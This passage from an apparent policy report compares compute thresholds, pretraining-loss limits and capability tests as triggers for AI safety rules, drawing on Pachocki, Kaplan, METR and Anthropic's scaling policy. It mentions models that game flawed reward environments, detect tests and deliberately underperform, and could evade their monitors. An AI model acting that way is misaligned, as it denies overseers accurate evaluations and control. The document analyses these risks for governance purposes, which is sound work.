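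Hooker instead proposed covering a top percentile of each year's models. This keeps the number of covered models manageable, but it loses one of the main advantages of a fixed compute threshold, which is that a developer can know in advance whether its model qualifies. A ranking by compute would also put an efficient frontier model below a wasteful mediocre one.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposed regulating companies instead of models, with a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. A few companies do most of the work at the frontier, and that group changes more slowly than the methods they use to train models. A company's duties could also cover its security, its internal use of AI and its unreleased models, which rules triggered by individual models handle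 poorly.

California and New York impose their heavier duties only when both the model exceeds 10^26 operations and the company's revenue exceeds $500 million. The revenue test therefore narrows the laws, even though it makes them seem to regulate the company. To do that, the states would have to extend the duties to the most capable models of any company above the revenue threshold, whatever the models' training compute. This short amendment would deal with most of the problem that Anthropic's disclosure revealed.

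Revenue is a poor measure of the company, however, because a laboratory with billions from investors and no product has almost none. New York's original bill instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amendment replaced this with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A spending test would be better, although it would also miss a small company that distils a strong model cheaply. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require further legislation.

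### Compute as a trigger for closer examination

The evidence supports Heim and Koessler's original proposal better than it supports the laws. A first filter must catch the models that matter, but it can raise many false alarms if all that follows is a notification and some tests. This is a reason for a low threshold with light duties attached. The American laws set a high threshold, and models that stay under it get no official examination.

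A filter can also use more than one number. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the AI Act for relying on a "unidimensional" threshold although the law was meant to be technology-neutral. The Commission's own research centre has proposed counting a model's users as well, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That would help with harms that grow with popularity, such as the spread of false information, but not with an unreleased model or one that a single skilled user could turn into a weapon. For those, the second test has to measure capability, and a model should qualify by meeting either test, so that it is still covered if one test misses it.

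By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendation on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Under SB 53, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favour measuring compute. But the law also requires the definition to cover the models at the frontier, and by Kaplan's account the current definition already misses some of them.

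## Limits based on how well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how well a trained model predicts text, so it reflects gains in efficiency that a count of training operations misses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his own company's losses and argued against relying on them. Both men want to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight, but they disagree about which measurement developers should use to decide when to stop.

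### Loss and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To test it, researchers take a text that they kept out of the training data and look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually followed. With pᵢ for the probability of the i-th token and N for the number of tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

The *cross-entropy loss*, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that actually appear in a text. Suppose a text has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 50%, 90%, 5% and 80%. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.11, 3.00 and 0.22, and the average is about 1.00. About three-quarters of the total comes from the token with a probability of 5%.

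*Perplexity* is the same information on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.76, or about 2.14, if the logarithms are natural ones, which is how Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains OpenAI's chart. (With logarithms to base 2 it would be 1.69.)

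Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. When a computer uses the model to store a text, it needs fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigned a higher probability. A loss of 0.76 equals about 1.1 bits per token. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. He thinks most of a model's abilities are latent in the compressor, and that later training and prompting bring them out.

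### Pachocki's proposal

All of OpenAI's figures come from a test set taken from the company's own code. In the table, "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
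| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The differences in loss look small compared with the changes in what the models could do. OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks pretraining research itself could change similarly as early as 2027, because people in that field have also missed simple ideas for years. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough to keep up.

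He therefore proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. He does not specify the first limit or the other measurements.

Loss is useful for setting limits because it has remained informative across generations of models. Developers soon have to replace ordinary benchmarks because models reach the top score, and a test written for a 2026 model would be of little use for measuring GPT-2. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and so before the model has learned to carry out long tasks on its own.

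But nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki stresses this, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from a handful of earlier models, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear there. A limit of 0.70 might come well before anything dangerous, or after it. Researchers could compare HIV viral load with deaths recorded in earlier trials, but there are no records for losses that no model has reached.

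The historical pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz points out that nearly everything about AI models has improved over time, so lower loss would correlate with greater mathematical ability even if it contributed little to that ability.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure:

1. Developers use different test sets and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare.
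2. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
3. It omits advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.
4. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the floor is above zero.

Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much progress a given fall in loss represents. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the error that a better model could still remove. If it is 0.65, the same fall removes 55%. Pachocki expects ever smaller improvements in loss to bring ever larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If that is right, evenly spaced limits on loss would allow a bigger jump in ability at each stage than the last.

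### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, because it helps a developer forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is Pachocki's third weakness, but he has numbers to show how serious it is. He compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. These are the figures according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply:

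| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed not to let a model's loss fall below 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the agreement, while o3, which scored 12 points higher, would have complied. Moving the limit doesn't solve the problem, because any limit that rules out o3 also rules out GPT-4.5, and a limit of 0.903, which rules out both, still allows o1, which also outscored GPT-4.5.

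These gaps are large. Epoch AI's own scores for two of the models, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, are close to Anthropic's. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equal about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, and almost none of that progress shows up in the loss. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

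*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model that predicts text very well is likely to have at least a certain level of ability, and reinforcement learning can add a great deal more. A low loss is therefore a reason for concern. But a safety limit is meant to ensure that the models it permits are not too capable, and a high loss does not show this.

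This argument is decisive against a limit on loss alone. It is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which also includes other measurements, though he doesn't name them.

Loss looks like a better proxy in Anthropic's more recent figures. The company measures it on different data and in different units, so the values below are not comparable with OpenAI's.

| Claude model (2026) | Pretraining loss | AECI |
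|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August model is out of order, and a straight line through the seven points accounts for about 90% of the variation in score. Mowshowitz's warning applies here too, because anything that improved steadily during 2026 would have fitted nearly as well. Still, loss seems to rank one company's models fairly well over a short period. It did much worse in 2024 and early 2025, when developers were greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would give them a reason to expand it again.

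### How developers would respond to a limit

Pachocki argues that loss has remained a reliable measure even though many research teams have worked hard to optimise it. But those teams were trying to lower it, and the most direct way to do that was to build a better model. A developer close to a limit would want its loss to be higher, and the measure's good record is little evidence that it would stay reliable when developers try to raise it.

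According to 机器之心, Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily raise the measured loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Developers usually adjust a model's parameters in smaller steps towards the end of training, which lowers the loss, and Kaplan thinks they could change this schedule. They could also add a second objective to pretraining or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Or they could replace next-token prediction with another method such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once.

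A company could undermine a limit on loss without meaning to cheat. If two training methods lead to equally good products, a company under the limit will naturally prefer the one that leaves a higher loss. The choice wouldn't hurt sales, because customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a score on a broad capability index is harder, because the company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. The agreement could prescribe how developers measure loss, down to the final steps of training, but someone would have to update the procedure whenever training methods changed.

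Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If even one of them contains a scoring mistake, intensive training can teach the model to pursue the score at the expense of the task. Kaplan links flawed environments to some of Anthropic's recent incidents.

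Kaplan also offers new data on four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with larger and stronger pretraining did better. He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

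Even without that problem, the four scores would support only part of his argument. They suggest that a stronger base model behaves slightly better after similar later training. Showing that a limit on pretraining would make AI less safe would require comparing equally capable models, some with a strong base and light reinforcement learning and others with a weak base and heavy reinforcement learning. Kaplan's concern about flawed environments is reasonable on other grounds, but these figures do not show whether it is correct.

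Lowering loss also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. This is much of why Pachocki wants to limit pretraining in particular. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but replies that the models developers use as monitors will also get stronger. He judges that limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be worse overall. Neither man has published a measurement comparing the two risks.

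Research would continue during a pause in pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's point that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. The first model after the limit was lifted might then be a much larger advance than the one the limit had delayed.

### Comparing companies

A common limit also needs a common scale, because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file of 1,000,000 bytes equally well, each with a total loss of 190,000. The first company's tokeniser divides the file into 250,000 tokens, so its model has a loss of 0.76 per token. The second company's tokeniser produces 200,000 longer tokens, so its model has a loss of 0.95. The second model looks almost as weak as GPT-3.5, though it predicts the file as well as the first model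 does.

The usual solution is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes).

Both models in the example score 0.274.

Microsoft has made one direct comparison without this conversion. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison is valid because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and OpenAI let it use the test set. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte on other test sets in future.

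A score in bits per byte still depends on the test set. OpenAI uses its own code as the test set, so a model trained on a lot of similar code will do better than one trained mostly on prose, even if the second model is more capable overall. Pachocki gives the example of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned from so little code that their loss on this test would be a poor measure of their general ability. A shared test would need a broader mixture of text, and people would have to argue about the proportions. It would also have to stay out of everyone's training data, which is difficult once several competitors have a copy. An independent body could keep the test and run it on each company's models.

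Until something like this exists, one can compare only the shapes of the companies' curves. Mowshowitz thinks this is enough to begin with, because the first thing to watch is how each company's models differ from its earlier ones. This is adequate for tracking progress but not for setting a common limit, since no one can say which value on Anthropic's scale corresponds to 0.70 on OpenAI's.

### The acceleration in 2026

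OpenAI's curve falls steeply at the end. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published models for METR. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

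OpenAI also has an unreleased model, which METR left out of the fit, with a loss of 0.732. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's window, in about two and a half months at the faster rate, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old rate. Any agreement on a limit in that region might therefore have to come very soon.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it's possible, since OpenAI's test set is small. He also notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have gone from 0.91 to 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and progress before 2026 would have been faster than it looks. The tokeniser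 change could therefore mean that the acceleration was smaller than the chart shows, but it couldn't explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

Anthropic's losses provide a partial check because they come from different data. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November the best internal model had reached 0.225, a rate of 0.043 a year. Anthropic's progress therefore sped up too, which makes it unlikely that the speed-up is purely an artefact, but its rate only about doubled.

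OpenAI's jump may have been larger partly because the company was catching up. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticised METR for leaving out this explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company released a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had not been able to use well before. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. If these explanations are right, the rate since February is a poor guide to 2027, and the estimate of two and a half months is probably too short.

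METR also found that the capability index has not sped up as much as the fall in loss, which counts against the proposal. The two should have sped up equally if equal falls in loss brought equal gains in ability. There is also no sign yet of the increasing returns that Pachocki expects as loss nears its floor. The index may be missing some new abilities, but for now nobody can reliably estimate the gain in capability from a given fall in loss.

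Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at METR, nevertheless welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around in many schemes for pacing AI development. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute. Kaplan also considers loss a far better guide to a model's ability than total training compute.

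### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures:

- the capability of the finished model, using an index such as Epoch AI's;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work people still take part in.

The first includes the gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out. The other two are closer to his and Pachocki's fear that developers will lose oversight of AI systems that build their own successors. Loss is not directly connected to monitoring or oversight.

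All three measures have the disadvantage of being available later than the loss. A developer knows the loss at the end of pretraining but can't test the finished model until reinforcement learning is over, when its own researchers may want to start using it. When Kaplan wrote, the model with Anthropic's lowest published loss was already the most capable one in use inside the company. He therefore combines his measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. During that time, outside evaluators with employee-like access could test it. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

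Loss could help decide which models have to wait for the full set of tests. If loss does give a lower bound on ability, a model below an agreed loss is capable enough to justify the delay and the tests, whatever its developer expects them to find. A model with a higher loss would still need a capability test before anyone could exempt it, because o3 would have looked weaker than GPT-4.5 on loss alone.

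## Capability tests as triggers for safeguards

Pretraining loss is an early and partial guide to what a finished model can do. Developers can also test the finished model, and since 2023 leading AI companies have attached *if-then* rules to such tests. If a model shows a specified dangerous ability, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it continues. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must protect the model better against theft and stop it from giving that kind of help.

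People who disagree about the future can agree on a rule like this. Someone who thinks dangerous models are ten years away loses little by promising to act if one appears sooner. The rule also applies however little compute a model took to train, so it avoids the main weakness of the American laws. But a test score is a proxy for the danger, and the company that would have to pay for the safeguards usually runs the tests.

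### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Other developers wrote similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the EU later drew on them.

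In May 2025 testers found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices make biological weapons, and Anthropic released it with the third level of safeguards, ASL-3. The policy had worked roughly as designed. But Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the warning signs that its tests would look for. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had set only high-level thresholds for ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

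The larger change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. Outsiders review some of these reports. The company also lists separately the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should have. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word.

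Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change, arguing that binding thresholds had distorted risk assessment. If a finding would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to look for an interpretation of the evidence that puts the model just below the threshold, and less reason to ask how dangerous the model is. On this view, people will report a worrying result more candidly when it doesn't automatically halt their work.

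One critic, aysja, replied that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, that is a sign that voluntary self-governance is failing. Mowshowitz agrees and describes the new policy as a plan that the company can change at any time.

Karnofsky's diagnosis is plausible. German banks reported lower default risks when the estimates determined how much capital they needed, and an AI company has even more to lose from a pause. Removing the consequence is one remedy, but another is to have someone outside the company do the measuring. Anthropic has taken only some steps towards that.

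The first risk report under the new policy does not help the case for candour without consequences. In it, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests.

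Anthropic was using a survey partly because its tests of AI research ability were becoming less useful. According to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, one of the company's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) described all of these tests as close to saturation. A test is *saturated* when models score too near the top for it to distinguish between them. The same card reported heavy users' estimates of how much the model sped up their work, with a median of twofold. wunan didn't believe these estimates because earlier METR research had found that people overestimate this effect.

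### The time horizon

METR designed its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, to compare models across many years, even though any one benchmark becomes too easy within a few. It places tasks on a common scale by how long each takes a human expert. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original tasks, which came from three collections. The easiest collection had 66 single steps from software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

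METR runs a model on every task, records which it completes, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

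For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* adds that the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only 27 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.405, which means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The rest of the curve follows:

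| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

METR first found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. After METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

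Then the test no longer had enough hard tasks. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that it was difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability because it had solved some of the hardest problems in the collection. It added that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

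A simplified example shows why the interval extends so far upwards. Suppose a test's ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, and the curve is as steep as the one for Opus 4.5. A model's horizon is 16 hours if it solves five of the ten, 32 hours if it solves six, and about 68 hours if it solves seven. Two lucky successes would therefore about quadruple the estimate. METR fits all the tasks together, which helps, but the short tasks provide little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

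If a company had promised to add safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, this measurement wouldn't be precise enough to show whether Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they take a lot of work to make, since an expert needs more than eight working days just to time a 66-hour task.

### Capability indices

A capability index gets round the shortage of long tasks by combining many benchmarks that already exist. Epoch AI's index (ECI) and Anthropic's internal version (AECI) use *item response theory*, a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who have sat different papers. The model is

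expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the recorded scores. No model has to take every test, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. The equation has the same form as METR's, except that METR measures difficulty with a stopwatch and the index infers it from the models' scores.

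Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a hard one with a difficulty of 150, both with α = 0.1:

| Capability C | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The easy benchmark barely distinguishes the last two models, but the hard one still separates them well. The index can therefore continue as old benchmarks saturate, provided that someone keeps adding new ones. If nobody does, small errors in benchmark scores will produce large errors in estimated capability. On the hard benchmark, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7. Epoch AI estimates recent progress at 14 points a year, so a few badly written questions could shift the estimate by half a year of progress.

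Using a single C also means assuming that abilities improve more or less together. That assumption is reasonable for tracking general progress, but a model with unusual skill in virology could have an ordinary score, so a company that wants a trigger for weapons safeguards still needs to test for that skill.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

An index is better suited to another danger in Anthropic's policy, that AI might speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. The threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

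From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether Anthropic was getting close. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and compute, and internal surveys, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, so it depended on the company's own test results.

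METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that scores on AECI had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

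The unreleased models matter a great deal to this estimate because they continue the steeper trend, which makes it harder to believe that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue this from the public models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

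METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these reports little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

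The confidence interval around 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An index has no natural unit, so no one can independently check whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Rodriguez reports that almost every version of the analysis came out near two, which makes the result sound more certain than Brinsa's range justifies.

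The estimate also depends on how fast Anthropic was progressing before. Suppose its scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If the earlier rate was really 13.6, the acceleration is only 1.4 times. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and suggested that the early Anthropic scores may understate the company's progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by a separate argument that treats part of Mythos's gain as a one-off because the model came from a much larger training run.

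The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data on the comparison with other companies, expecting to undermine METR's result, but ended up convinced of it. The case for some acceleration is therefore fairly strong, but the case for a doubling depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't see.

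Even a real doubling might be confined to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Much of research is messier, such as deciding which experiment to run. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned it could be overstating the acceleration for this reason. The index could also understate the acceleration. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests hadn't sped up much during a period when models began solving famous open problems.

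### The redactions and the disputed threshold

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and which conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods from competitors but a poor one for withholding them from a government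 inspector bound to secrecy, though no such inspector took part.

The dispute over the threshold concerned an earlier date. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's progress by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and the company considered this more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

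METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November, writing that from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. Rodriguez reports that the company has since said so in a filing for its stock-market listing. It based this on the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and said that it was evaluating the implications.

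"Less than a factor of 2" accurately described 1.97, but no measurement in the investigation was precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The episode also complicates Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic had already given up its commitment to pause, yet it still publicly described a borderline result as below the threshold. It may have done so in good faith, but a threshold can tempt a company to report results this way even when crossing it wouldn't force a pause, because crossing it still brings expensive security work and bad publicity.

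A better rule for a noisy measure is to add safeguards when the company can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when its testers found only that the model might help novices. The same rule, applied to the acceleration threshold, would have required the extra safeguards by August at the latest.

### What a score leaves out

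A test shows only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, a process called *elicitation*. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools, or too little time or compute. It may also detect that it is being tested and underperform. Although a success establishes that a model has an ability, safety rules rely on failures to declare a model safe, and a failure doesn't establish that the ability is absent.

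Companies can reduce this problem by testing as an attacker would, with the model's refusals removed, good tools, many attempts and some extra training on the task. They can also set the trigger below the level they consider dangerous. If better tools might double a model's time horizon after release, and the danger begins at 40 hours, the trigger should be no higher than 20 hours. The margin also has to cover measurement error, and an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 would exceed almost any margin.

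Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Marco object that benchmarks influence training. Once a benchmark matters, developers train on similar problems, and some of its questions may end up in the training data. Because of this Goodhart problem, different amounts of tuning could account for part of the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 in METR's comparison of companies.

The usual defenses against tuning models to benchmarks are to keep test questions secret, replace them often and combine many benchmarks, so that tuning for one has little effect on the total. Secrecy and replacement work for a while, but combining benchmarks helps less if developers tune for all the popular ones at once. For tests of dangerous abilities, however, the incentive is largely reversed. A company that wants to avoid new safeguards would like a low score, and it can get one by making little effort to draw out the model's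 abilities. Training on the test would lead to a false alarm, which is less harmful than missing a dangerous ability.

A score can also reflect the hardest work a model sometimes manages without showing what it gets right almost every time. The headline time horizon of Opus 4.5, for example, is nearly five hours at a required success rate of 50%, but the horizon falls to 27 minutes at 80%.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with high test scores can run a research project alone.

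A model's unreliability is a much weaker reason to relax about misuse. Someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software can try again after a failure, and if each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once in 89% of cases. A trigger meant to prevent such attacks should therefore measure the model's best performance. Its worst performance matters more when a company uses the model as part of the safeguard, for example to watch other models for signs of an attack, because an attacker needs the monitor to fail only once.

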